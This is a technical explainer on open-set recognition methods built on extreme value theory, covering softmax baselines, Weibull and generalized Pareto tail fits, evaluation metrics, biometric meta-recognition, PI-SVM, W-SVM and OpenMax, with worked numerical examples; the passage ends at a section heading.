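# Rejecting unknown classes with extreme value theory: OpenMax, the extreme value machine and Weibull-fitted network activations

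## Unknown inputs, simple thresholds and the statistics of extremes

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. An ordinary image classifier only does the sorting. If it is trained on labelled examples of a thousand kinds of object, for example, it gives one of those thousand labels to any picture, even a picture of something else. The problem doesn't show up in standard tests because their pictures come from the same classes as the training pictures. It can be dangerous in use, and Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, mention a driverless car that has to treat every object on the road as an instance of some training category.

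One family of remedies uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. It includes OpenMax, the first open-set method for deep networks, and the extreme value machine. These methods all work in roughly the same way. They measure something about the training examples, usually a distance, and fit a distribution, most often a Weibull, to only the most extreme measurements. They then reject a new input if its own measurement looks implausible under that distribution.

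The related field of out-of-distribution detection covers any shift between training and test data, such as a change of camera or a new kind of object, and its output is usually just a yes or no. Open-set recognition concerns new classes, but the system must also label inputs from known classes correctly. The need to do both affects how researchers score these systems.

### A classifier with no output for "none of these"

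Take a network that knows three classes: cat, dog and horse. An image passes through many layers, and the last of them before the output yields a list of numbers, the deep features φ. A final linear layer multiplies this list by a table of weights W and produces one number per class. These are the logits, z = Wφ. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog) + exp(z_horse))

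Given an image of a truck, the network might output logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These add up to one because the denominator covers only the three known classes, which leaves no probability for "truck". Even if the logits were equal, each class would receive a third, and the predicted class would still be one of the three. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) make this point in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* when they write that softmax "by construction" cannot reject all of the known classes.

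The wrong answer can also be a confident one. Write δ for the gap between the largest logit and the runner-up. With K classes, each of the K − 1 losing exponentials is at most e^(−δ) times the winning one, so the winner's probability is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−δ)). Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, put the same bound as a sufficient condition: the probability exceeds 1 − ε whenever

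δ > ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(K − 1)

For three classes and 99% confidence, the right-hand side is 4.60 + 0.69, or about 5.3. The condition does not depend on whether the picture shows a cat, so a truck with logits 7, 1 and 0 would meet it and be classified as a cat with probability 0.997.

Fixing this with a fourth output for "something else" requires examples to train it on, and the list of things that are not cats, dogs or horses is endless. Dhamija and colleagues therefore divide classes into three kinds. Known classes are the ones the model has to name. Known unknown classes are others for which the developer has collected examples, perhaps trucks and teapots, to use in training or validation. The remaining classes appear only at test time. Dhamija and colleagues call these "unknown unknown", while van den Bergh and colleagues, like much of the later literature, call them "unknown".

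Known unknown examples stand in for the unknown classes, sometimes poorly. Dhamija and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, using either letters or everyday colour photographs as known unknowns. Training with letters made the network more robust against photographs, but training with photographs did not make it more robust against letters. Letters look like digits, so training on them helps the network learn the boundary between digits and other shapes. A developer who cannot predict what the unknown inputs will look like cannot be sure of choosing useful examples, which is part of the appeal of methods that need only the known classes.

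### Two scores and a threshold

The simplest way to reject an input is to compare a score that the network already computes with a threshold θ. If the score is at least θ, the system outputs the predicted class; otherwise it outputs "unknown". Two such scores are the standard baselines.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the class probabilities, max_c y_c. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it for detecting both misclassified inputs and inputs from outside the training distribution. They warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence when viewed in isolation. An MSP of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the input belongs to a known class, but the method requires only that known inputs tend to score higher than unknown ones.

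The maximum logit, max_c z_c, is the largest of the raw outputs before softmax is applied. Vaze and colleagues proposed it as an open-set score. The maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability pick the same class for a given input, since softmax preserves the order of the logits, but they can rank the familiarity of two inputs differently.

| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax probabilities | MSP | Maximum logit |
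|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 2 |
| 7, 6, 5 (five added to each) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 7 |
| 4, 2, 0 (each doubled) | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867 | 4 |

Adding a constant a to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by e^a, so the factor cancels. MSP doesn't change, but the maximum logit changes by a. Softmax therefore preserves the differences between logits and discards their common level.

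Doubling the logits does change MSP, as the last row of the table shows. In a network without bias terms, doubling the length of the feature vector φ doubles every logit, so MSP depends on the magnitude of the features. Vaze and colleagues write in one place that softmax "cancels out" this magnitude, but their weaker statement elsewhere, that it removes much of it, is the accurate one.

Each score fails in some easily constructed cases. Suppose a cat photograph has logits 10, 8 and 5, and a truck photograph has logits 4, 0 and −1. MSP is 0.876 for the cat and 0.976 for the truck, so no threshold on MSP can keep the cat and reject the truck. A threshold on the maximum logit can, because the cat's is 10 and the truck's is 4. If the two images' logits are swapped, the maximum logit fails instead.

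Which case is more common depends on how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs, and the evidence is mixed. In the digit network of Dhamija and colleagues, the feature vector had an average length of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for inputs from classes outside the training set. Vaze and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the usual training loss, which falls when the features of easy examples grow longer and when those of hard examples shrink; inputs from new classes tend to look like hard examples. Shorter features for unknown inputs favour a score that keeps the magnitude. But van den Bergh and colleagues note that another group found longer features for unknown inputs on large image collections and built a method on that finding, so the definitions alone do not determine which baseline is better.

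With either score, the developer still has to choose θ. Without unknown examples, the natural approach is to fix the share of known inputs that the developer is willing to reject wrongly. If that share is 5% and there are 1,000 held-out known inputs, θ goes near the fiftieth-lowest score, which is fairly stable. At 0.1%, θ depends on a single input. Below that, the held-out data cannot determine θ without an assumption about the shape of the tail. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) study this regime for two-class problems, where the error rate a user wants is smaller than one divided by the number of examples, and they use extreme value theory to supply the assumption.

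### Limit laws for maxima and exceedances

Extreme value theory began in cotton research. Sagar, Subhash and colleagues (2024), in *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*, recount how Leonard Tippett, working for the British Cotton Industry Research Association, noticed that the weakest fibres in a thread determine its strength. With the statistician R. A. Fisher, he derived the possible limiting distributions for the extremes of many independent draws. Just as the central limit theorem says that averages of many draws tend towards a normal distribution, largely regardless of how the draws are distributed, this result says that maxima tend towards one of a small family of distributions.

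The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem makes this exact. Let X₁, …, X_n be independent draws from one distribution and M_n their maximum. If there are constants c_n and s_n > 0 for which (M_n − c_n)/s_n settles down, as n grows, to a limiting distribution that is not a single point, then that limit is a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)), wherever 1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ > 0

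Here μ is the location, σ > 0 is the scale, and ξ is the tail index, which controls the shape. When ξ = 0, the formula means its limit as ξ → 0, which is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)).

The sign of ξ determines which of the three types applies. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, for heavy tails that fall off like a power of x. A ξ of zero gives the Gumbel type, for tails that fall off roughly exponentially. A negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull type, in which the maximum cannot exceed μ − σ/ξ.

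Three textbook distributions show where the types come from, and the only tool needed is the fact that (1 + c/n)^n tends to e^c.

If the draws are exponential with mean 1, so that P(X > x) = e^(−x), then P(M_n ≤ x + ln n) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution. Maxima of normal and log-normal draws also have Gumbel limits. If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, then for negative x, P(M_n ≤ 1 + x/n) = (1 + x/n)^n, which tends to e^x, a reversed Weibull distribution with ξ = −1 and an upper bound of zero. If the draws follow a Pareto distribution, the usual model for large fortunes, with P(X > x) = x^(−3) above 1, then P(M_n ≤ n^(1/3)·x) tends to exp(−x^(−3)), a Fréchet distribution with ξ = 1/3.

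A maximum is a wasteful summary of a sample, because it keeps one number and discards the rest. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem deals with every value above a high threshold u. Under the same condition, as u climbs towards the top of the distribution, the amount by which a value exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(X − u ≤ y | X > u) ≈ H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0 and 1 + ξy/σ_u > 0

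with 1 − exp(−y/σ_u) as the version for ξ = 0. The tail index ξ is the same number as in the GEV. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, also give the link between the scales, σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ), and the ceiling in terms of the exceedances: when ξ is negative it lies at u − σ_u/ξ. This last formula is useful in practice, since it turns a fit to observed values into an estimate of the largest value that could ever occur.

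The same three distributions serve again, and for them the GPD happens to be exact at any threshold inside their range.

| Tail index | Type of limit for the maximum | Largest possible value | Familiar example | Chance of exceeding u by more than y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ < 0 | Reversed Weibull | Finite | Uniform on 0 to 1 (ξ = −1) | 1 − y/(1 − u) |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | Infinite for the exponential | Exponential (mean 1) | e^(−y) |
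| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | Infinite | Pareto with exponent 3 (ξ = 1/3) | (1 + y/u)^(−3) |

The two theorems lead to different ways of preparing data. Suppose a class has 1,000 training distances. To use the GEV, one would cut them into 20 blocks of 50 and fit the 20 block maxima. To use the GPD, one would take the 20 largest distances, subtract the threshold from each, and fit the results. The two sets generally differ, because one block may hold three of the largest distances and another none. Vignotto and Engelke stress that a fit to the largest values of one sample falls under the exceedance theorem. Most of the open-set methods use such a set of largest values, and its size, η, is their main setting.

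Both theorems require independent draws from one distribution. They also require that a limit exists, which is an assumption about the tail. Gruffaz and colleagues point out that proving this for a given distribution is generally harder than proving the equivalent for averages. The results are asymptotic, and Sagar and colleagues explain that the speed of convergence depends on how closely the original tail resembles a GPD. According to Gruffaz and colleagues, convergence is slow for the log-normal. The theorems were not developed with neural networks in mind, and whether distances inside a network meet the conditions is an empirical question.

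### The Weibull and its mirror image

The Weibull distribution that gives many of these methods their name has the distribution function

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) for d above τ, and 0 below it

The shift τ is the smallest possible value. The scale λ sets how far above τ the values spread. At d = τ + λ, F equals 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, whatever the shape. The shape κ controls how sharply F rises around that point. With τ = 2, λ = 4 and κ = 2, a distance of 5 gives F = 1 − exp(−0.5625) = 0.430, and a distance of 10 gives 1 − exp(−4) = 0.982.

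This function has a floor and no ceiling. The reversed Weibull in the GEV family has a ceiling and no floor. They are mirror images, and a change of sign takes one into the other, since the smallest of a set of distances is minus the largest of their negatives: min D = −max(−D). If the distances cannot fall below τ, their negatives cannot rise above −τ, and when the maximum of the negatives has a reversed Weibull limit it takes the form

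W(x) = exp(−((−τ − x)/λ)^κ) for x below −τ, with κ = −1/ξ

Then P(min D ≤ d) = P(max(−D) ≥ −d) = 1 − W(−d), which is the ordinary Weibull function F(d) above. So the Weibull is the limit law for minima of quantities bounded below, and the reversed Weibull for maxima of quantities bounded above.

The distance to a nearest neighbour is a good example of a quantity with a Weibull limit. For a fixed point inside a cloud of training data in p dimensions, the chance that a random training point lies within a small distance d is proportional to the volume of a ball of radius d, so it grows like d^p. The chance that all n training points lie further away than d is then about (1 − C·d^p)^n for some constant C, which tends to exp(−(d/λ)^p) after rescaling. The nearest distance therefore has a Weibull limit with τ = 0 and shape κ = p. Vignotto and Engelke prove the equivalent statement that the negated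 distances have tail index ξ = −1/p.

Some of the best-known methods fit an ordinary Weibull to the *largest* distances in a class. The theorem for maxima does not directly justify this without further argument, because it gives a Gumbel, a Fréchet or a reversed Weibull, not an ordinary Weibull. The ordinary Weibull may still describe those distances well.

### AUROC and AUOSCR

Comparing one rejection score with another calls for a measure that does not depend on anybody's choice of θ. Two are in common use, and a toy test set is enough to compute both by hand. Suppose a system sees four known inputs and two unknown ones, with these acceptance scores:

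| Input | Score | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Known A | 0.95 | Correct |
| Known B | 0.80 | Correct |
| Unknown P | 0.75 | (none is correct) |
| Known C | 0.70 | Wrong |
| Known D | 0.50 | Correct |
| Unknown Q | 0.45 | (none is correct) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. The four known and two unknown inputs form 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. A and B each score higher than both unknowns, and C and D each score higher than only Q, so the known input scores higher in 6 of the 8 pairs and the AUROC is 0.75. Scores assigned at random would give 0.5 on average.

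Input C counts as a success here, although the system accepted it under the wrong label. To catch such errors, Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate curve, which plots the correct classification rate, CCR(θ), against the false positive rate, FPR(θ), on the horizontal axis as θ falls. CCR(θ) is the share of known inputs with both the right class and a score of at least θ. FPR(θ) is the share of unknown inputs with a score of at least θ. AUOSCR is the area under the curve.

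In the toy example, CCR reaches 2/4 before any unknown input is accepted. Once θ has dropped to 0.75, P is accepted and FPR is 1/2. Accepting D then raises CCR to 3/4 before Q is accepted. The curve has height 0.5 over the first half of the axis and 0.75 over the second, so the area is 0.625. The same value comes from counting the pairs in which the known input scores higher than the unknown one and is also classified correctly, which are 5 out of 8. Actual evaluations have thousands of inputs, and *OpenAUC* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice as integrating the curve numerically.

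CCR can never exceed the ordinary accuracy on the known classes, so neither can AUOSCR. The example has an accuracy of 0.75, and even a perfect rejection score could not raise its AUOSCR above that. AUOSCR also penalizes confident mistakes more than uncertain ones. If A were the misclassified input instead of C, accuracy and AUROC would both stay at 0.75, but AUOSCR would fall to 0.5.

AUROC exceeds AUOSCR by the share of pairs in which a *misclassified* known input outranks an unknown one, so the score that is better on one measure can be worse on the other. Vaze and colleagues tested both baselines on a network trained on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a small image collection. Going from MSP to the maximum logit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered AUOSCR from 51.4% to 50.7%. By subtraction, misclassified known inputs outranked unknown ones in 17.5% of pairs under MSP and 18.9% under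 the maximum logit.

Van den Bergh and colleagues advise against relying on AUOSCR alone, because it mixes two abilities and is harder to interpret than accuracy and AUROC side by side. An area can also hide the part of the curve that a user cares about. In one test by Dhamija and colleagues, with digits as known classes and Devanagari characters as unknown ones, thresholding softmax gave a CCR of 90% when the system could accept one unknown input in ten, 8% at one in a hundred, and zero at one in a thousand.

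## Predicting recognition errors from the tail of the match scores

Extreme value methods for rejecting inputs grew out of face and fingerprint recognition. A biometric system compares a query, such as a photograph, with every person enrolled in its gallery and returns the person with the highest similarity score. In *Meta-Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) use the term "meta-recognition" for a second system that uses the first system's scores to predict whether that system's answer is right. If it predicts failure, the operator can take another photograph, ask a person or consult another algorithm.

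Scheirer and colleagues predict recognition errors from the match scores alone. Image quality was the obvious predictor at the time, since a very bad photograph usually leads to a wrong match, but they cite experiments in which out-of-focus face images produced better match scores than sharp ones.

### An outlier test for one query

A query yields one score per enrolled person, and at most one of those scores is a match. One score is too few to model the distribution of match scores for that query, so the test models the non-match scores, of which there are hundreds. The null hypothesis is that the top score is also a non-match, which would mean recognition failed. If the top score is too high to be consistent with the other scores, the test rejects the null hypothesis and predicts that recognition succeeded.

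For a tail size η and a threshold θ, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the scores and keep the η + 1 highest.
2. Set the top score s₁ aside and fit a Weibull distribution F to the other η.
3. Compute F(s₁), the fitted probability that a non-match score from the tail falls below s₁.
4. If F(s₁) > θ, predict that the answer is right. Otherwise predict that it is wrong.

Leaving out the top score matters because a true match would stretch the fit towards itself and then look ordinary under it.

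Suppose two queries each have a top score of 82, and their next nine scores are as follows.

| Query | Top score | Next nine scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 58, 55, 53, 51, 50, 48, 46, 45, 43 |
| B | 82 | 79, 76, 74, 72, 71, 69, 67, 66, 64 |

A plain threshold on the top score has to treat both queries alike. To run the test on query A, fix the shift τ at 40, a little below the lowest of the nine, and subtract it. This leaves the values x = 18, 15, 13, 11, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3. Maximum likelihood picks the shape and scale that make these values most probable. The shape κ solves

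Σ x^κ ln x / Σ x^κ − 1/κ = mean of ln x

and the scale is λ = (mean of x^κ)^(1/κ). The solution is κ ≈ 2.3 and λ ≈ 11.2, so the top score gets

F(82) = 1 − exp(−((82 − 40)/11.2)^2.3) ≈ 1 − 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Query B's nine scores are each 21 higher than query A's, so the same κ and λ fit them with τ = 61. The top score, 82, is only 21 above the shift, and F(82) = 1 − exp(−(21/11.2)^2.3) ≈ 0.986. With θ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, which Scheirer and colleagues report often works well, the test accepts the answer to query A and flags the answer to query B.

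The threshold has to be this close to 1 because the top score is the largest of ten, and the largest of ten ordinary draws is usually high. A conventional threshold would be far too lenient. Query B's top score is at the 98.6% point of the fitted distribution, so it would pass a test at the 5% level. But the largest of ten draws from that distribution would exceed this point about 13% of the time (1 − 0.986¹⁰), so the score is not unusual.

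The fitted probability can depend heavily on the arbitrary choice of τ. If τ for query A is 30 instead of 40, the fit becomes κ ≈ 4.75 and λ ≈ 21.7, and the chance of a non-match scoring above 82 drops from about 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻²⁷. The same change for query B gives F(82) ≈ 0.995. Neither verdict changes, but the probabilities should not be taken literally. Nine points give very little information about events that rare, so θ is best treated as a cut-off to tune on queries with known answers.

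### Why a Weibull

Scheirer and colleagues say that the presence of scores in the tail does not by itself justify using extreme value theory. They justify it by imagining the gallery divided into "portfolios", each with its own best score. Most of the highest scores in the whole gallery will be the best in their portfolios, so the limit law for maxima applies to them. Because similarity scores are usually bounded above and below, they conclude that the limit must be of Weibull type. They also relax independence to exchangeability, under which the order of the scores carries no information.

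The argument has two gaps. First, the top η scores are not a set of portfolio maxima, so the theorem that applies to them is the one about exceedances, not the one about maxima. Second, an upper bound doesn't guarantee a Weibull limit. If P(X > x) = exp(−x/(1 − x)) for x between 0 and 1, X can't exceed 1, but its tail thins so quickly near 1 that the maximum has a Gumbel limit.

The choice of distribution therefore depends mainly on experiment. Scheirer and colleagues fitted three distributions to the scores of two face recognition algorithms. The Weibull and the reversed Weibull predicted errors about equally well, and both did better than the GEV. The GEV includes the reversed Weibull as a special case, so its extra flexibility seems to have made the predictions worse, possibly by making the fits less stable.

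### The experiments

The tests covered face, fingerprint and object recognition, as well as image retrieval. Each query counted as one trial, in which the predictor classified the top-ranked answer as right or wrong.

| Data | Recogniser | Queries | Wrong answers | Tail size η (share of scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET faces | Elastic bunch graph matching | 1,204 | 269 | 200 (17%) |
| BSSR1 faces | Algorithm C | 517 | 55 | 75 (14.5%) |
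| BSSR1 faces | Algorithm G | 517 | 81 | 75 (14.5%) |
| BSSR1 fingerprints | One matcher, two index fingers | 517 per finger | 69 and 36 | 75 (14.5%) |
| ALOI objects | SIFT image features | 500 | 273 | 25 to 200 (5% to 40%) |
| Corel images | Four image descriptors | 1,624 each | 264 to 508 | 25 (50%) |

A predictor has two error rates, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it flags as wrong. Raising θ lowers the first and raises the second, and the equal error rate is their value when they are equal.

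Scheirer and colleagues compared the Weibull test with two simpler methods on the FERET faces. The Weibull test had an equal error rate of roughly 10%, compared with 20% for a plain threshold on the top score. The other method, T-norm, rescales the scores using statistics of the query's presumed non-matches and then applies a threshold. It did better than the plain threshold but worse than the Weibull test at every setting.

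Across the 1,204 queries, a check with a 10% error rate on both sides accepts about 27 of the 269 wrong answers and flags about 94 of the 935 right ones. About 3% of the accepted answers are then wrong, compared with 22% without any check and nearly 7% with the plain threshold.

That gain is useful, but the evidence for it comes from one algorithm on one collection. Scheirer and colleagues also show the curve for the best tail size, which slightly overstates their method's performance. They don't test whether the gap between the two highest scores predicts errors. The gap is 24 for query A and 3 for query B, so it would separate the two examples above without any fitting.

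The sequel, *Learning for Meta-Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2012), compares a trained classifier with the statistical fit. The classifier needs examples of right and wrong answers, whereas the Weibull fit needs only the scores of the current query and some way to choose η and θ.

More recent work supports the idea that the tail of one query's non-match scores has a regular shape. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) predicts how well an image search would work among 100 million irrelevant images without indexing all of them. It draws a random 5% sample, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to each query's highest scores for irrelevant images, and extrapolates to the score of the correct image. Its predictions of mean average precision, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, had an average error of 0.005. Counting the irrelevant images that outranked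 the correct one in the sample gave predictions that were 0.037 to 0.068 too high.

This is good evidence for fitting tails, but the setting was easier. The samples from the 100-million-image pool contained millions of scores, whereas the biometric tests had hundreds, and errors on single queries can cancel out in an average. Sagar and colleagues warn that extreme value results may be inaccurate for very small samples, and the Corel fits used 25 of 50 scores.

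### Combining several recognisers

A system with both a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher has to merge two lists of scores that may be on different scales. *Meta-Recognition* proposes dropping any matcher whose answer looks like a failure before merging the rest. It demonstrates error prediction for each matcher separately but leaves the merging to future work.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Fusion*, use the fit to put the scores on a common scale. They replace each score s with a w-score, F(s), taken from the fit for the recogniser that produced it, and add up the w-scores for each person.

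Suppose the face matcher returns the scores of query A, with 82 for Ann and 35 for Bea, who is far down the list. The fingerprint matcher returns the scores of query B multiplied by ten, which puts Bea first with 820 and Ann third with 760. Adding the raw scores gives Bea 855 and Ann 842, so Bea wins simply because the fingerprint matcher uses a larger scale. The w-scores for face and fingerprint are 1.00 and 0.86 for Ann, and 0 and 0.99 for Bea. Adding these makes Ann the winner by 1.86 to 0.99, because she stands out on the face matcher and is near the top on the fingerprint matcher.

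Other distributions can also be fitted to the tail, perhaps with better results. *Score Normalization in Multimodal Systems* compares the w-score with a normalization based on the GEV, using identification and verification rates on four test sets. The GEV version was better on all eight rates, by 0.1 to 12.4 percentage points. This reverses the ranking in *Meta-Recognition*, although the tasks differ, and suggests that the choice between these distributions depends on the application.

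### What an outlying score shows

The test rejects the hypothesis that the top score is another non-match. This shows only that one class stands out from the others for this query, not that the query belongs to that class.

The difference may not matter much when a stranger at a face recognition gate looks about equally unlike everyone in the gallery. All the scores are then ordinary non-matches, and the top one will rarely be an outlier. But if the stranger is the sister of someone enrolled, her score against that person may be far higher than the rest, and the test will then accept the wrong identity with high confidence.

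Object classes make this problem worse because some are much more alike than others. If a classifier knows 199 kinds of vehicle and one kind of animal, the dog, a photograph of a wolf will score much higher on "dog" than on any vehicle. The outlier test will then accept the match, even though the wolf belongs to an unknown class. Deep networks can also score one class far above the rest without good reason. In the paper that introduced OpenMax, Bendale (2016) describes images that look meaningless to humans but that networks assign to a known class with high confidence.

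The test can also flag a correct answer. Suppose query A is correct but the person's identical twin is also enrolled, so the second score is 80 instead of 58. Including the twin's score changes the fit to κ ≈ 1.36 and λ ≈ 13.6, and F(82) drops to about 0.99, which is low enough for the test to flag the match.

The biometric experiments don't show how often such cases arise, because their results combine wrong top answers of every kind, with no separate figure for people missing from the gallery.

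### From one query to one class

A wolf scores much higher as a dog than as a vehicle, but it may still be a poor example of a dog. A method has to compare the wolf's dog score with the scores of actual dogs to detect this. The Weibull distribution then describes a class instead of a query, so the developer can fit it once, during training.

Two methods from 2014 made this change using support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM for the class "dog" learns a boundary between training examples of dogs and those of all other known classes. Its score h(x) is zero on the boundary, positive on the dog side and negative on the other side. The training examples that determine the boundary are called support vectors.

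In the common SVM with a radial kernel, h(x) is a constant b plus a weighted sum of terms that shrink to zero as x moves away from the training examples. Far from all the data, h(x) approaches b, so if b is positive, the SVM accepts points as members of the class no matter how far away they are. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues later designed an SVM whose accepted region stays bounded (*Open-Set Support Vector Machines*, 2016).

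Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, introduced the PI-SVM. For each class, it takes the positive scores of that class's own training examples and keeps the lowest ones, which lie just inside the boundary. The tail size is one and a half times the number of support vectors on the positive side. It then fits a Weibull to these scores and uses the distribution function as a probability of inclusion:

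P(x) = 1 − exp(−((h(x) − τ)/λ)^κ)

The Weibull is a limit law for minima, so the theory applies better to these low scores than to the high ones in the biometric test. The method assigns a new input to the class with the highest probability of inclusion, after weighting by how common each class is. If that probability is below θ, it labels the input "unknown".

Earlier Weibull calibration of SVMs fitted the scores of the negative class and treated an input that didn't belong to that class as positive. Jain and colleagues give the example of a gender classifier that computes the probability of "female" as one minus the probability of "male". This inference fails when inputs can come from unknown classes. For example, a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles could label a wolf as a dog because it isn't a vehicle.

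The W-SVM, which Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014) describe in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, models the scores on both sides of the decision boundary and adds a third check. It fits one Weibull to the class's own scores near the boundary and a reversed Weibull to the negative scores closest to it, then multiplies the resulting probabilities of inclusion and exclusion. It uses the product only if a one-class SVM, trained on examples of the class alone, also accepts the input. The one-class SVM's probability falls as the input moves away from the known data, so the accepted region is bounded. According to the developers' page at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, the W-SVM is generally more accurate than the PI-SVM but takes more computation to run.

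| Method | Scores in the fit | Side of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier SVM calibration | Other known classes | Negative |
| PI-SVM | The class's own examples | Positive |
| W-SVM | Both, plus a one-class model of the class's own examples | Both |

For a single class, the PI-SVM's Weibull does nothing that a threshold could not do. P(x) rises with h(x), so with equally common classes the condition P(x) ≥ θ is the same as

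h(x) ≥ τ + λ(−ln(1 − θ))^(1/κ)

The fit gives each class its own threshold. With θ = 0.07, τ = 0 and κ = 2, a class with λ = 0.4 requires a score of at least 0.11, and a class with λ = 1 requires at least 0.27. The fit also makes scores from different SVMs comparable, which matters when an input passes the thresholds of two classes.

Jain and colleagues tested the PI-SVM by withholding classes during training. They trained it on 15 letters of the alphabet and added up to 11 others during testing, then in another experiment trained it on six handwritten digits and added the remaining four. The PI-SVM kept a higher F-measure, a score that combines precision and recall, than the standard SVMs with thresholds, and it beat the earlier Weibull calibration by a large margin. On photographs from 88 classes, where each classifier had to detect a single class, its F-measure was 12% to 22% above that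 of the previous best open-set method, the 1-vs-Set Machine.

In these experiments, Jain and colleagues set the threshold θ to half the "openness" of the test, which is calculated from how many classes appear in training and how many in testing. For the full letter test, this gives about 0.07. In deployment, the number of unknown classes is not known in advance, so θ could not be set this way. Every method that produced probabilities got the same θ, but 0.07 may be much stricter on one method's scale than on another's. The results therefore reflect each method's calibration at one setting as well as its ability to tell known from unknown inputs. AUROC or AUOSCR would have separated the two better.

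Jain and colleagues did their fits with libMR, a C++ library with a Python wrapper that came out of the meta-recognition work. Terrance Boult and Walter Scheirer developed it with help from others. According to its PyPI page, it is meant to keep track of the shifts and sign changes that are easy to get wrong in such fits. It has separate functions for SVM scores, scores where larger is better and scores where smaller is better. The developers gave up an earlier attempt to patent the method and released this version under a permissive open-source licence. OpenMax later used libMR to fit distances instead of match scores.

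## Fitting a Weibull distribution to distances from the class mean

The PI-SVM compares a wolf's dog score, a single number, with the scores of actual dogs. OpenMax, introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016), makes the same kind of comparison with all of a network's logits at once. It averages the logits of each class's training examples, measures how far each example lies from that average, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. If a new input is far from its predicted class's average even compared with those distances, the prediction is doubtful, and OpenMax lowers that class's logit.

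### From logits to a fitted tail

The method starts from a finished network and doesn't retrain it. For each known class j, the developer does the following:

1. Run the class's training examples through the network and keep the ones that it classifies correctly.
2. Record the logits of each, v(x) = (v₁(x), …, v_N(x)), where N is the number of known classes.
3. Average these vectors to get the class's mean activation vector (MAV), μ_j.
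4. Compute the distance from each kept example to μ_j.
5. Fit a Weibull to the η largest distances, which gives a shift τ_j, a scale λ_j and a shape κ_j.

The network assigns a new input x to the class j with the highest logit, which isn't always the class with the nearest MAV. The developer then measures the distance d between v(x) and μ_j and computes F_j(d), the value of class j's Weibull distribution function at d.

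The paper's pseudocode has two slips in its notation. It defines the training data as v_j(x), which looks like a single logit, but the code that Bendale and Boult released averages the whole vector. It also writes the distance as ‖x − τ‖, whereas the text uses the distance from x to the MAV.

Bendale and Boult used AlexNet, an early deep network for image classification, with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Their software passes ten crops of every image through the network and keeps a separate MAV and Weibull fit for each class and crop. The model has 10,000 MAVs of 1,000 numbers each, and 10,000 Weibull fits. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the network classifies 1,224 of the 1,300 training images correctly. Each of the ten fits for this class uses the 20 largest of those 1,224 distances, or 1.6%.

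The network classifies 94% of the tench training images correctly, but only about 57% of ImageNet's validation images across all classes. Tench may be easier than most classes, but a gap this large suggests that the network fits its training images much better than new ones. If so, new images of known classes may lie further from the MAV than the training images do, and OpenMax would then reject too many of them. A developer can check for this by computing the same distances on held-out images.

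### Why the whole vector of logits

Bendale and Boult rule out modeling the softmax probabilities, which are the network's final output. They consider an extreme value fit to these probabilities meaningless because softmax deliberately renormalizes the scores.

Another option is to model only the class's own logit, as the PI-SVM does with its score. Bendale and Boult reject this because networks classify "fooling" images with high confidence, even though these are meaningless images that other researchers had generated by evolutionary search or gradient ascent on the pixels. A high logit for "baseball" is therefore weak evidence that an image resembles the baseballs in the training set.

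The other 999 logits carry more information. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks, whales and large fish, and leaves those for birds and baseballs low. Bendale and Boult hypothesize that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern like this, which the MAV summarizes as one point. The procedure that generates a fooling image raises one class's probability without reproducing the pattern. It can do so by lowering other logits, which shrinks the softmax denominator. Bendale and Boult suggest this is why many fooling images have large regions of very low logits.

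An unknown species of shark also raises the logits for sharks and whales, so its vector may lie close to a known shark's MAV and the method may fail to reject it. Bendale and Boult report that their system is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones. In one of their examples, it labels a subway train as a streetcar.

### Correct examples, one mean and a separate fit for each class

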